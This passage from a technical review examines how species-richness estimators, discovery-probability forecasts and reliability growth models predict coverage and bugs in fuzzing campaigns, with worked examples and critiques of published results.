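where $\hat\gamma^2$ measures how much the probabilities of the rare species differ. If they were all equal, $\hat\gamma^2$ would be zero and dividing by the coverage would be enough. The method assumes that an average and a measure of spread describe the rare species well enough, and the cutoff at ten is arbitrary. ICE tends to underestimate when species are very numerous and very uneven, which Liyanage and colleagues consider typical of fuzzing.

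*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives a small example. A language model answered the same question fifteen times, and its answers had six distinct meanings. One meaning appeared eight times, two appeared twice and three appeared once. All six count as rare under ACE. The sample coverage is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, so the first correction raises the estimate from six meanings to 7.5. The correction for unequal frequencies raises it to 11.8, which leaves 5.8 meanings unseen. Chao's bound, without the factor $(n-1)/n$, gives 2.25 unseen meanings.

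In the example's assumed distribution, 21 meanings remain unseen, each with a probability of 0.01, so their combined probability is 0.21. Good-Turing estimates this combined probability closely, at 3/15, or 0.20, but both estimates of the number unseen are far below 21. The same fifteen answers would have been just as likely if the 0.21 had been divided among 210 meanings, because the likelihood of those answers depends only on the probabilities of the meanings that appeared.

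### How many more species a longer campaign would find

An operator may care less about the total than about what another day of fuzzing would find. If a campaign of *n* inputs continues for another *tn*, the expected number of new species is approximately

$$\sum_i e^{-np_i}\left(1-e^{-tnp_i}\right)$$

when species are rare. The first factor is the chance that a species is unseen so far, and the second is the chance that it appears in the extension. The expected number of species seen exactly *k* times so far is about $\sum_i e^{-np_i}(np_i)^k/k!$. Expanding the second factor as a power series therefore produces the expected counts $E[f_k]$ one after another, and replacing them with the observed counts gives the Good-Toulmin series:

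$$\hat U(t) = f_1t - f_2t^2 + f_3t^3 - \dots$$

For another 1,000 inputs in the running example, *t* is 0.1. The first two terms are 1.2 and −0.06, and the later ones are negligible, so the operator can expect about 1.1 new species.

At *t* = 1, which doubles the campaign, every power of *t* equals 1, so the estimate is the number of species seen an odd number of times minus the number seen an even number of times. The singletons and doubletons contribute 12 − 6 = 6. If the other 62 species split between odd and even counts roughly at random, they typically add or subtract about eight. At *t* = 2, a species that appeared in 20 inputs contributes about minus a million, and one that appeared in 21 contributes about plus two million. These contributions cancel on average over many campaigns but not within any one of them, so the series stops giving usable estimates beyond a doubling.

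Smoothed versions give less weight to the later terms. Böhme cites a 2016 proof by Orlitsky and colleagues that extrapolation from n inputs can reach a sample about $\log n$ times as large, and that no method can guarantee more. For 10,000 inputs, the larger sample would be roughly nine times the original. But the guarantee is for error relative to the number of additional inputs, so an error of hundreds of species over a million additional inputs would count as tiny.

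A formula by Shen and colleagues treats all unseen species as equally likely. If an estimate puts their number at *u*, each has a probability of about $q = f_1/(nu)$ per input, which divides the Good-Turing estimate equally among them. The expected number of new species in *m* more inputs is then

$$u - u(1-q)^m.$$

With *u* = 12, the formula predicts 7.6 new species in the next 10,000 inputs and 11.4 in the next 30,000. Its predictions don't diverge as the campaign continues, but they can never exceed 12 new species. If Chao's bound is far below the true value, the forecast will also be too low.

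In Böhme's experiments with AFL on six programs, from the eighteenth hour onwards, forecasts of up to four hours ahead were within 2% of the actual number of paths. This is a lenient test because the error is relative to all the paths found so far. On the video library FFmpeg, ten campaigns found an average of 2,554 paths by the 48th hour and 2,568 by the hundredth. A forecast that AFL would find no new paths in those 52 hours would have been wrong by about half a percent.

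Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction for small samples, in which a few chance sightings can change the estimate considerably. The correction moves a Good-Toulmin forecast towards half of the largest possible number of discoveries, and moves it further when singletons make up more of the observed species. In their example, the corrected forecast is 1.02 new meanings in the next five answers, against an expected 1.03. However, the uncorrected forecast of 1.00 uses only the first term of the Good-Toulmin series. The full series gives 0.78, which the correction raises to 0.80, so the smoothed Good-Toulmin forecast of 0.83 in the same comparison would have been closer to the expected value. The paper also reports more stable forecasts across 360 experiments with artificial distributions and text. None involved fuzzing, and reducing the noise from singletons doesn't help with species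 too rare to leave any trace in the sample.

### Testing the estimates on programs

Böhme's six programs also provide a test of Chao1. He ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each and recorded the estimated share of paths found. For OpenSSL, a cryptography library, the six-hour estimate implied about 1,200 paths in total, but AFL had found 1,356 by the 48th hour. For Libxml2, the 48-hour estimate implied about 9,900 paths, but AFL had found an average of 10,846 by the 800th hour. For FFmpeg, the six-hour estimate was too high. It implied almost 3,400 paths, about 800 more than AFL had found by the 100th hour, when it had found an estimated 99.6% of paths.

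Böhme reports that the error tended towards zero on all six programs as the campaigns went on. But he measured it against the estimate of the total made at 100 hours in the same run, so it had to be zero at that point. A better test would use programs whose true total is known.

Liyanage and colleagues looked for such programs in a collection of week-long campaigns, in which 11 fuzzers ran on 32 programs. Only one program's coverage showed a discernible ceiling, so they turned to five small C programs with between 63 and 228 basic blocks. AFL++ covered everything it could reach in each of them within a million inputs, and ten times as many inputs added no coverage. Using more than 990 repeated campaigns per program, they compared seven estimators: three versions of Chao2, the two jackknives, ICE and a modified ICE for very diverse communities.

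All the estimates started too low. On two programs, the fuzzer got stuck at an obstacle and had to run ten to a hundred times as many inputs to get past it, and the estimates stayed low throughout. As the fuzzer approached the true total, the estimates rose above that total and then converged on it. After the initial period, six of the seven estimators were within 15% on average. The jackknives did best, and iChao2, which is meant to improve Chao's bound by also using the species seen three and four times, did worst.

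The researchers then ran AFL++ on six larger programs for a week, with 30 campaigns per program. The true totals are unknown, but coverage at the end of the week shows whether earlier estimates were too low. The table gives average numbers of basic blocks, together with the number that a static analysis tool, SVF, considered reachable from the source code alone:

| Program | Covered after a day | First-order jackknife | ICE | Chao2 | Covered after a week | Static analysis |
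|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 | 16,241 | 17,237 | 22,555 | 8,850 |
| Freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439 | 6,629 | 6,836 | 7,204 | 1,512 |
| Gif2png | 486 | 486 | 486 | 486 | 506 | 700 |
| Jasper | 3,959 | 4,004 | 4,254 | 4,517 | 4,584 | 13,712 |
| Jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 | 2,454 |
| Readelf | 2,716 | 2,871 | 3,105 | 3,105 | 3,056 | 11,215 |

On five of the six programs, coverage after a week exceeded every estimate the seven methods had made after a day. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates false peaks, after the mountaineering term for a peak that looks like the summit but hides a higher one. Even after a week, the methods' estimates did not always agree. On FFmpeg, the second-order jackknife estimated that 130 blocks remained undiscovered, while iChao2 estimated almost 53,000.

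The static tool was no better. Its count of reachable blocks is supposed to be an upper limit, but on FFmpeg and Freetype2 the fuzzer covered several times that many. On the five small programs, the tool marked every block as reachable, including 124 blocks in the program *replace* that the fuzzer never reached. A longer run eventually improves the statistical estimates but not the static analysis. Liyanage and colleagues recommend using the static count as an upper bound and the statistical estimate as a lower bound, but their results show that neither is dependable.

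AFL++ changes its input distribution as it runs, which could explain the false peaks. To test this, the researchers treated the block frequencies recorded during the week as fixed probabilities and simulated new campaigns from them, so the true total was the number of blocks seen in the real week. The false peaks still appeared. Until a simulated campaign reached about a tenth of the length needed to find every block, the estimates contained almost no information about the total. After that, they came within 3% of it, and the jackknife estimators were again the most accurate.

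So if a fuzzer needed 30 days to reach everything, a jackknife would be accurate after about three. But an operator on day three doesn't know whether the campaign needs 30 days or 3,000, and if it needs 3,000, the estimate would be worthless. The simulation is also easier than real fuzzing, because every block in it had appeared at least once in a week, so none could be rarer than that.

### Changing the sampling unit

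The number of species a fuzzer can find doesn't depend on whether the analyst counts inputs, minutes or hours, so analysts can check estimates by comparing those from different sampling units, even without knowing the true total. If the operator of the running example divided the 10,000 inputs into 100 batches, a doubleton's two inputs would fall in the same batch only about 1% of the time. The numbers of singletons and doubletons would therefore hardly change, and the estimate would stay about the same.

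When sightings come in bursts, the estimates depend on the choice of sampling unit. A greybox fuzzer may mutate one seed input thousands of times in a row and hit the same rare branch 50 times within a minute, then never again. This branch is common if the sampling unit is an input, but if the unit is an hour, it is a singleton and raises every estimate in this section.

This check comes from mutation analysis, in which testers make small changes to a program and see whether their tests detect them. Some changes have no effect that any test could detect, so researchers want to estimate how many are detectable. *Empirical Evaluation of Frequency Based Statistical Models for Estimating Killable Mutants* (Kuznetsov, Gambi and colleagues, 2024) applied species estimators to this problem, with test methods or whole test classes as sampling units. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage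 Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) cites the variation in estimates between units as evidence that the estimators are unreliable.

Their own paper is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before the experiments take place. The researchers intend to test twelve estimators in two ways. One uses artificial programs with known totals. A generator produces random grammars and converts each into a parser, a program that checks whether its input follows the grammar. The structure of the grammar determines the program's branches, loops and function calls, and the generator can add parts that no input can reach. The researchers plan to generate 100 parsers of about 100,000 lines each and run 100 AFL++ campaigns of at least 24 hours on every parser, which would take at least 27 years of computing time on a single processor.

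The researchers hypothesize that the true total will lie within the estimators' 90% confidence intervals. But this is a strange test for Chao's estimators, which give lower bounds, because a lower bound can work as designed even when its entire interval lies below the true total. The researchers acknowledge that results for parsers may not carry over to other kinds of program.

The other planned experiment uses 32 real programs and varies the length of the sampling unit, for example from 5 to 60 minutes. The researchers expect each estimate to fall within the confidence intervals of the others. A large disagreement would show a problem, most likely that the sampling units are not independent draws from one distribution. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because species that never appeared are missing from the data regardless of the unit's length.

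### Deciding with a lower bound

A lower bound can give an operator a reason to continue. In the running example, the campaign has found at most 87% of the species if the bound holds. Setting the number of unseen species to 12 also gives a rough cost for going further. The number of additional inputs needed to reach a share *G* of the estimated total is approximately

$$\frac{nf_1}{2f_2}\ln\left[\frac{\hat f_0}{(1-G)\hat S}\right].$$

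For 95% of 92 species, this comes to about 9,600 inputs, so the campaign would have to be almost twice as long. If the real total is higher than 92, the operator will have found less than 95% of the species after those inputs.

The bound can't show that a campaign is nearly complete. An estimated share of 99% means that the fuzzer has found at most 99%, and the real share could be 50%. Böhme nevertheless labels campaigns nearly complete once the estimated share reaches 98%. An operator who applied that threshold to the average Chao2 estimates from the week-long experiments would have stopped the Gif2png and FFmpeg campaigns at fifteen minutes, missing 8% and 38% of the blocks found by the end of the week. The operator would have stopped the Jsoncpp campaign at three hours, missing 3%.

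One day into the FFmpeg campaign, the first-order jackknife put the share of blocks found at 99.6%, and an operator who trusted it would have stopped. AFL++ covered 47% more blocks during the rest of the week. Chao2 put the share at 89%, which was still far too high, but an operator who trusted it would have continued. The jackknife's better average accuracy comes from campaigns already close to saturation, so it is a poor reason to prefer the jackknife when the operator doesn't yet know whether saturation is close.

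## Correcting the estimates for a fuzzer that learns as it runs

The formulas for discovery probability and species richness assume that every input comes from the same distribution. A blackbox fuzzer meets this condition, but a greybox fuzzer doesn't, because it adds each input that reaches new code to the seeds it mutates. This changes the input distribution and makes nearby code and bugs easier to reach. Adaptive bias is the error this causes in an estimator designed for a fixed distribution.

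### How old inputs hide a new opportunity

Suppose a greybox fuzzer has one seed, A, and has mutated it 100,000 times. Nearly everything within reach of A has turned up at least three times. The last of these inputs passes a check and enters a function that no earlier input had entered, so the fuzzer keeps it as a second seed, B. The function has 20 further branches. A mutation of B reaches any given one of them with probability 1 in 1,000 and never reaches two at once, while a mutation of A practically never reaches any. If the fuzzer now picks A and B equally often, the chance that the next input finds a new branch is

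$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{20}{1{,}000} = 0.01.$$

The only singleton is the entry to the function, so Good-Turing gives 1/100,000, or 0.00001. This is a thousand times too low because the denominator counts mutations of A, which provide no information about what mutations of B will find.

The estimate recovers slowly. About 500 of the next 1,000 inputs mutate B, and on average they find eight of the 20 branches, six of them exactly once. This ignores the seeds that these finds would add. With 12 branches left, the next input has about a 0.006 chance of finding another. Good-Turing now estimates that chance as 6/101,000, or 0.00006, which is still a hundred times too low.

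A run without crashes is just as misleading. If one of the 20 branches contains a crash, the fuzzer will have run 100,000 inputs without triggering it by the time it adds B. The rule of three would then bound the residual risk at 0.00003, but the next input triggers the crash with probability 0.0005.

Böhme's original study reported that the estimators performed well even on AFL. Three years later, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded that estimators for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. If an engineer stops when such an estimate falls below the allowed risk, the campaign might have to run orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level. Böhme and his colleagues argue that residual risk can't be estimated directly for a greybox campaign, and recommend estimating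 the discovery probability as an upper bound on that risk.

*Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) describes related experiments with LibFuzzer, another greybox fuzzer. The discovery probability fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against the number of inputs, $n$, on logarithmic scales, so it was roughly proportional to $n^{-c}$ for some constant $c$. Under this relationship, an estimate that is too low can lead an engineer to stop far too early. If the estimate is always 100 times too low and $c$ is 1, the true probability takes 100 times as many inputs to reach the threshold as the estimate does. If $c$ is 0.5, it takes 10,000 times as many.

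Böhme and his co-authors also showed that adaptive bias shrinks as the campaign goes on, under assumptions that Liyanage calls realistic. Their proof uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Intuitively, a fuzzer that has *k* seeds and picks all seeds equally often generates only $1/(k+1)$ of its inputs from a newly added seed, so each new seed changes the distribution less than the one before.

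But the discovery probability shrinks too, so even a small change in the distribution can be large by comparison and can make Good-Turing unreliable late in a campaign. With 1,000 seeds already in the collection, adding a seed like B, whose mutations reach new code 2% of the time, raises the discovery probability by about 0.00002. If that probability was one in a million before, it is now about twenty times higher.

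### The reset and mean local estimators

Böhme and his co-authors proposed two repairs. The first, the reset estimator, counts singletons only since the fuzzer added its last few seeds. Let $f_{1,\alpha}$ be the number of species that appeared in exactly one input since the start of a window covering the last α stretches between seed additions. Lee and Böhme give the estimator as

$$\hat U_{\text{reset}}(n) = \frac{f_{1,\alpha}}{n}.$$

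They describe this as a moving window, but *n* in their formula is the number of inputs in the whole campaign. In the example, the 1,000 inputs since the fuzzer added B contain six singletons. Dividing six by 1,000 gives 0.006, which is correct, but dividing it by all 101,000 inputs gives the same 0.00006 as before.

Dividing by the length of the window can make the estimate far too high when the window has just opened. Every branch that the first input runs is then a singleton, even if earlier inputs ran it thousands of times, so the estimate can start in the hundreds. A larger α provides more data but includes more inputs from older distributions.

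The second repair, the mean local estimator, keeps a separate record for each seed. The distribution of mutations from one seed stays the same even when the collection grows, provided the mutation procedure doesn't change. The estimator applies Good-Turing to each seed and weights the results by how likely the fuzzer is to pick that seed next:

$$\hat U_{\text{local}}(n) = \sum_s q_s\hat u_s, \qquad
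\hat u_s = \begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } n_s = 0\\[2pt]
\dfrac{1}{n_s+2} & \text{if } n_s > 0 \text{ and } f_{1,s}=0\\[6pt]
\dfrac{f_{1,s}}{n_s} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}$$

Here $q_s$ is the probability of picking seed *s*, $n_s$ is the number of times the fuzzer has mutated it, and $f_{1,s}$ is the number of singletons among those mutations. The middle case is Laplace's rule for an event that has not occurred in $n_s$ trials, and it keeps the estimate above zero.

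After the extra 1,000 inputs in the example, A has one singleton (the entry to the function) in about 100,500 mutations, so it contributes almost nothing. B has six singletons in 500 mutations, so the estimate is ½ × 6/500 = 0.006, which is correct. But when the fuzzer has just added B, the formula assigns B a value of 1, so the overall estimate is 0.5, which is fifty times too high.

Lee and Böhme added a third version, which replaces each seed's singletons with its singleton clusters, the dependency-aware count that they had introduced for blackbox fuzzing. They ran all three estimators on greybox campaigns of 24 hours, with 20 repetitions for each of their eight programs. They set α to 1, so the reset estimator counted only since the last seed. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors:

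| Program | Reset: times too low | Mean local: times too high | Mean local with clusters: times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 180 | 28 | 2.3 |
| Freetype2 | 310 | 30 | 10 |
| Libxml2 | 100 | 76 | 15 |
| Libjpeg | 7,400 | 38 | 22 |
| Zlib | 8,500 | 600 | 600 |
| Libpcap | 195,000 | 13 | 11 |
| Jsoncpp | 1,200 | 740 | 680 |
| Libpng | 29,000 | 45 | 42 |

Clusters help most on the larger programs, where one input often reaches a long stretch of new code. On Sqlite3, the average estimate from the original mean local estimator was above 4, although a probability cannot exceed 1. With clusters, each seed's value and the total are at most 1.

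On Zlib and Jsoncpp, clusters make little or no difference. Lee and Böhme explain that the fuzzer often adds seeds that it has not yet mutated, and the default value for these seeds dominates the total. (They give the default as 0.5 here but as 1 in the formula.) With a default of 0.5, if a tenth of all picks would go to such seeds, the estimate can't fall below 0.05, even if the other seeds are finding nothing.

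The true values in this comparison are themselves doubtful. On Zlib, Lee and Böhme measured an average discovery probability of 0.0036 over the day. Their blackbox runs processed about 7,700 inputs a second, so at that probability some 2.4 million inputs would each have reached code that no earlier input had reached. But Zlib has only 1,775 basic blocks, so at most 1,775 inputs can have done so.

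The likely cause is the measurement procedure, which Lee and Böhme describe as similar to the one in their blackbox experiments. There, they took the next *n* inputs and counted how many reached code that had not been covered at the start. In a greybox campaign, the fuzzer keeps the first input that reaches a new block and mutates it, so thousands of later inputs may run the same block, and the procedure counts every one. If this is what happened, the reset estimator underestimates by less than the table shows, and the two mean local estimators overestimate by more.

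For a security decision, the mean local estimator with clusters is the safest of the three, because it leads the operator to continue too long rather than stop too early. But the extra fuzzing may be impractical. The estimates were on average 33 times too high across the eight programs. If the discovery probability falls in proportion to 1/*n*, the operator would run about 33 times as many inputs as necessary.

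### Why Good-Turing errs in both directions

Lee and Böhme state that Good-Turing substantially overestimates the discovery probability, but also that it underestimates this probability in greybox fuzzing. Both statements are correct because the errors have different causes. When one input reaches many new blocks at once, each block counts as a singleton, which makes the numerator of $f_1/n$ too large. When the fuzzer has changed its distribution, old inputs make the denominator too large. A greybox campaign can have both problems, while a blackbox campaign has only the first.

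Go back to the point in the example where six branches have appeared once and the true discovery probability is 0.006. Suppose now that each of these branches leads into a stretch of new code, and that the species are basic blocks:

| New blocks per find | Singletons | Good-Turing estimate | Compared with the true 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.00006 | 100 times too low |
| 20 | 120 | 0.0012 | 5 times too low |
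| 100 | 600 | 0.006 | correct |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.06 | 10 times too high |

The value in the third row is correct only by coincidence, and an operator has no way to recognise this. Correcting only one of the errors can make the estimate worse. If the operator replaced singletons with clusters but still divided by all 101,000 inputs, the estimate would be 0.00006 in every row.

### Forecasting the coverage rate

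An operator may also want to know when the coverage rate will have fallen to a level at which fuzzing is no longer worth the cost. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage and colleagues forecast this rate by cutting the greybox campaign into overlapping stretches and treating each one as a small blackbox campaign. Their sampling unit is a 15-minute interval, and they record which basic blocks the fuzzer ran in each one. The method has four steps:

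1. For every interval *i* so far, take the stretch from interval $i^{1-\alpha}$, rounded down, to interval *i*. With α = 0.1 and 100 hours of data, the last stretch runs from about hour 55 to hour 100.
2. Shuffle the intervals within the stretch. Each block keeps its total number of sightings, but its sightings no longer depend on when the fuzzer learned to reach it.
3. Go through the shuffled intervals one at a time. After the *j*-th, count the singletons and doubletons so far and estimate the coverage rate as

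$$\hat U(j) = \frac{f_1}{j}\cdot\frac{(j-1)f_1}{(j-1)f_1+2f_2}.$$

4. Plot all the estimates against time on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line to the later ones, and extend it into the future.

Shuffling leaves the estimate at the end of a stretch unchanged, because the totals are the same in any order. It changes the estimates within the stretch, which would otherwise reflect the order in which the fuzzer discovered things. Shuffling averages out change only within a stretch, so the choice of α matters. A longer stretch gives more data but mixes distributions that differ more. A small α worked best on four of the five test programs, as expected if adaptive bias is the main problem.

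The researchers compared the method with one by Chao and Jost, which takes the number of undiscovered blocks from Chao's bound and treats those blocks as equally likely. Its forecasts fall exponentially, much faster than a straight line on logarithmic scales. (The paper's formula for this baseline gives the cumulative number of new blocks, so anyone repeating the comparison has to take the difference between successive values.)

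The test data came from 30 week-long AFL++ campaigns on each of five programs. For forecasts that looked ahead by half the campaign's current length, the average logarithmic error ranged from 0.07 to 0.9 with the regression and from 0.2 to 2.9 with Chao and Jost's method. If these errors are orders of magnitude, as the paper treats them, the regression was off by a factor of 1.2 to 8 and Chao and Jost's method by a factor of 1.6 to about 800. For campaigns longer than 50 hours, the regression's error was at least an order of magnitude smaller on four of the five programs. It also stayed nearly constant for more distant forecasts, while the error of Chao and Jost's method generally grew.

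The regression was slightly worse, however, on Freetype2 during roughly the first 50 hours, when it had few estimates to fit. The two methods mostly performed about equally on Readelf, a tool for inspecting program files, where the researchers suggest adaptive bias was weaker.

They also chose a target rate for each program and checked the actual rate around the time when each method predicted that the campaign would reach the target:

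| Program | Target, new blocks per 15 minutes | Actual rate above target, regression | Actual rate above target, Chao and Jost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freetype2 | 0.52 | 72% | 149% |
| Gif2png | 0.02 | 53% | 88% |
| Jsoncpp | 0.02 | 85% | 122% |
| Jasper | 0.12 | 37% | 154% |
| Readelf | 0.22 | 143% | 97% |

These are medians, and only the differences on the first three programs are statistically significant. For those three, the regression's error is 30% to 52% smaller, although the paper reports an improvement of 35% to 77%. Both methods predicted that the rate would fall sooner than it did. An operator using the regression on Freetype2 would typically have stopped while the fuzzer was still finding blocks at 1.7 times the intended rate.

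The measured rates also need some caution because, when a stretch contained no discoveries, the researchers widened their averaging window until it included one, so the measured rate never reached zero. This favours a method whose forecasts stay well above zero, particularly on Gif2png and Jsoncpp, where the fuzzer found very little late in the week. A straight line on logarithmic scales also can't hold forever, because a program has a finite number of blocks. If the rate falls no faster than 1/*t*, where *t* is time, the line eventually predicts more new blocks than the program contains.

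### When singletons equal doubletons

In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues examine a proposal from earlier work that avoids correcting the estimators. It suggests waiting until the number of singletons equals the number of doubletons, called the singleton-doubleton equilibrium. According to this hypothesis, coverage feedback no longer helps the fuzzer much by then, so adaptive bias is small and estimates of species richness are reliable. The proposal also holds that from this point on there are at most as many undiscovered species as singletons. An operator could then estimate the total number of species at the equilibrium and continue until the fuzzer has covered that many.

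The earlier work proves the claim about undiscovered species when all species are equally likely and each input shows one of them. With 1,000 such species, the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons are equal after 1,999 inputs, at about 271 each. About 135 species are still undiscovered, half the number of singletons. Chao's bound reduces to $f_1/2$ at the equilibrium, which is correct in this case.

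If we add another 1,000 species, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per input, the equilibrium still occurs after about 2,000 inputs with 271 singletons, but about 1,135 species are undiscovered. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that some programs may have no equilibrium, and that the proposal relies on such cases being rare. The added species cause a different problem, because the equilibrium does occur but the bound is wrong.

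The equilibrium also has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve feedback. For rare species and a fixed distribution, the expected number of species found grows by $E[f_1]/n$ per input, and the expected number of singletons changes by $(E[f_1]-2E[f_2])/n$. The first-order jackknife is approximately the sum of the two, so it changes by

$$\frac{2\left(E[f_1]-E[f_2]\right)}{n}$$

per input. It rises while singletons outnumber doubletons, stops rising at the equilibrium, and falls afterwards. This happens with a blackbox fuzzer too. A peak in the jackknife estimate is therefore no evidence that a greybox fuzzer has stopped learning.

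That peak may not be the last. In the example with two groups, the jackknife estimate peaks at about 1,136 species, although the total is 2,000. It then falls towards 1,000 and stays near it until the rare group begins to appear, at around a million inputs. A greybox fuzzer can have the same problem. Just before the fuzzer found seed B, it had no singletons and no doubletons, so the two counts were equal, yet 20 branches were about to come within reach.

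Attanayake and colleagues plan two experiments to test the hypothesis. In the first, they will run a greybox fuzzer on real programs from the same seeds, with and without coverage feedback, and check whether the two estimates of reachable coverage agree at the equilibrium. If the estimates differ, the researchers will continue the campaigns to see whether the estimates converge. In the second, they will use generated parsers with a known total to check the estimates' accuracy.

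The researchers recognise that agreement in the first experiment would not show that either estimate is correct. Disagreement would also be hard to interpret, since the estimates could differ only because the two campaigns reached different parts of the program. For example, a fuzzer without feedback may practically never pass a four-byte check, so the code behind it is missing from that fuzzer's frequency table, while the greybox fuzzer gets through the check one byte at a time.

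Adaptive bias is the number of new species that the greybox fuzzer finds with its next input minus the number that the blackbox fuzzer finds with its own. This difference can reach zero while feedback is still helping, because a greybox fuzzer that has already found the easy branches may discover new ones no faster than a blackbox fuzzer that still has easy branches left.

The study is a registered report for a fuzzing workshop held in February 2026, and no paper with results appears to have followed by early October 2026. Until one does, operators have little reason to treat the equilibrium as a signal to stop fuzzing.

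## Fitting reliability growth models to bugs found over time

The species estimators require a count of how often each species appeared, but many teams have only a list of bugs and when they found each one. Since the early 1970s, engineers have fitted curves to such lists to predict later failures. They call these curves reliability growth models because a program becomes more reliable as its developers repair it. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) reports more than a hundred such models, but three early ones contain most of the ideas.

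### Three models

Jelinski and Moranda's model of 1972 starts with a program that contains *N* bugs. Each bug causes failures at the same rate φ, and developers repair it perfectly as soon as it has caused one. While they wait for the *i*-th failure, $N-i+1$ bugs remain, so the failure rate is

$$\lambda_i = \varphi(N-i+1)$$

and the average wait is $1/\lambda_i$. With 100 bugs and a rate of 0.02 per hour for each, the first failure comes after half an hour on average. When only one bug is left, the average wait for it is 50 hours. Every repair lowers the failure rate by the same 0.02 per hour.

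Goel and Okumoto (1979) treat the number of bugs found by time *t* as a Poisson variable with mean

$$m(t) = a\left(1-e^{-bt}\right).$$

Here *a* is the expected total number of bugs, and *b* is the rate at which each remaining bug turns up. This is the species discovery curve for the case where all bugs are equally easy to find.

An analyst fits the model by looking for the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed times most probable. If a campaign of length *T* found *n* bugs and the average time of these finds was $\bar t$, the best values satisfy

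$$\bar t = \frac{1}{b}-\frac{T}{e^{bT}-1}, \qquad a = \frac{n}{1-e^{-bT}}.$$

The first equation gives *b*, and the second then gives *a*. The estimated total therefore depends only on the length of the campaign, the number of bugs found and the average time at which they were found. If that average is half of *T* or more, there is no evidence that discovery is slowing, and the estimated total is infinite.

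Musa and Okumoto (1984) use a logarithm instead:

$$m(t) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1+\lambda_0\theta t)$$

The failure rate starts at $\lambda_0$, and each bug found multiplies it by $e^{-\theta}$. With θ = 0.02, each bug lowers the rate by about 2%, so early repairs reduce it by more than late ones. This is plausible if the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. The predicted number of bugs found grows without limit, although a real program has a finite number. Malaiya (2020), in *Quantitative Cyber-Security*, considers the formula usable as long as the prediction stays below the real total, which he says it nearly always does in practice.

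### Two curves that agree until the data end

Suppose that a Goel-Okumoto curve has *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.02 per hour, while a Musa-Okumoto curve has θ = 0.02 and $\lambda_0$ = 2.32 per hour. They predict these numbers of bugs:

| Hours | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39.3 | 38.5 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 60.0 |
| 75 | 77.7 | 75.0 |
| 100 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| 200 | 98.2 | 116.5 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 192.9 |

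The curves differ by at most 3.4 bugs during the first 100 hours. A Poisson count of about 65 typically varies by eight, so data from a single campaign would seldom show clearly which curve fits better.

Suppose bugs arrive as the Musa-Okumoto curve describes, but the analyst fits the Goel-Okumoto model after 100 hours. The average discovery time is 36.3 hours, compared with the 34.4 hours expected under the other curve. That difference is smaller than the average's standard error of about 2.8 hours. The analyst would estimate a total of 105 bugs, with 19 left to find, but the campaign would find another 106 over the next 900 hours.

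Fuzzing for another 100 hours would usually be enough to choose between these two curves, because one predicts 12 more bugs and the other 30. But other curves could match the better-fitting one up to 200 hours and diverge from it afterwards. A good fit to the observed data therefore doesn't determine the number of remaining bugs, which depends on the part of the curve that nobody has observed yet.

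### The assumptions, applied to fuzzing

A reliability growth model can predict failures in use only if the tests resemble that use. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe the models as sophisticated extrapolation and write that nobody knows how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from failure data collected in another. A fuzzer's inputs are mostly malformed files and strings that an ordinary user would never produce, so a curve fitted to the bugs it finds can't predict how often the program will fail for users.

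That may be acceptable to a security team, which mainly wants to know what else the fuzzer would find. Malaiya recommends testing corner cases and rare combinations for security bugs, because attackers look there. For such a team, the curve has to predict only the fuzzer's later finds. Even that prediction can fail in greybox fuzzing, because the earlier find times give no information about bugs that a new seed makes reachable.

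The assumption of perfect repair matters less within a single campaign, because the fuzzer usually keeps running the same unrepaired program and the analyst counts each bug only the first time it appears. This works if the analyst can recognise repeated crashes as the same bug, and if the bugs already found don't hide others. For example, a crash near the start of a parser ends the run before the later code executes, so the fuzzer may not find bugs in that code until the first bug is fixed.

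Over months of continuous fuzzing, however, developers repair the program and add features. Littlewood and Strigini note that a model can easily allow for repairs that have no effect, by adding a parameter for their probability. Repairs that introduce new bugs are much harder to model, and a single bad one can make the program less reliable than before. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* raises a related problem for software updated daily or weekly. Most growth models assume a fixed set of bugs and can describe only an improving program, but each update may add bugs.

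The Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto models also assume that all bugs are equally easy to find. E. N. Adams's 1984 study of IBM software is the best-known evidence against this. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in data from large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Malaiya shows Adams's figures for one product, in which hardly any faults with high failure rates remained.

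If the Goel-Okumoto example had 50 more faults like these, they would make up a third of the 150 bugs, but the expected number of them found in 1,000 hours would be 0.001. The curve would still level off at 100, and the analyst would conclude that no bugs were left. Adams's rates come from ordinary use, so a fuzzer may trigger some of these faults much sooner and may never trigger others. In either case, a model that assumes equal rates tends to give a total that is too low, just as species estimators do when some species are much rarer than others.

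In Malaiya's example, a European Space Agency C program of about 100,000 lines, the exponential model's estimate of the total number of faults rose as testers found more. An estimate that rises this way is of little use for judging how many faults remain. Malaiya's alternative relates the number of faults found to code coverage, and extrapolates the roughly straight line that appears once coverage is high enough. With 28 faults found and 33 known to exist, it estimated totals of 36, 44 or 48, depending on the measure of coverage.

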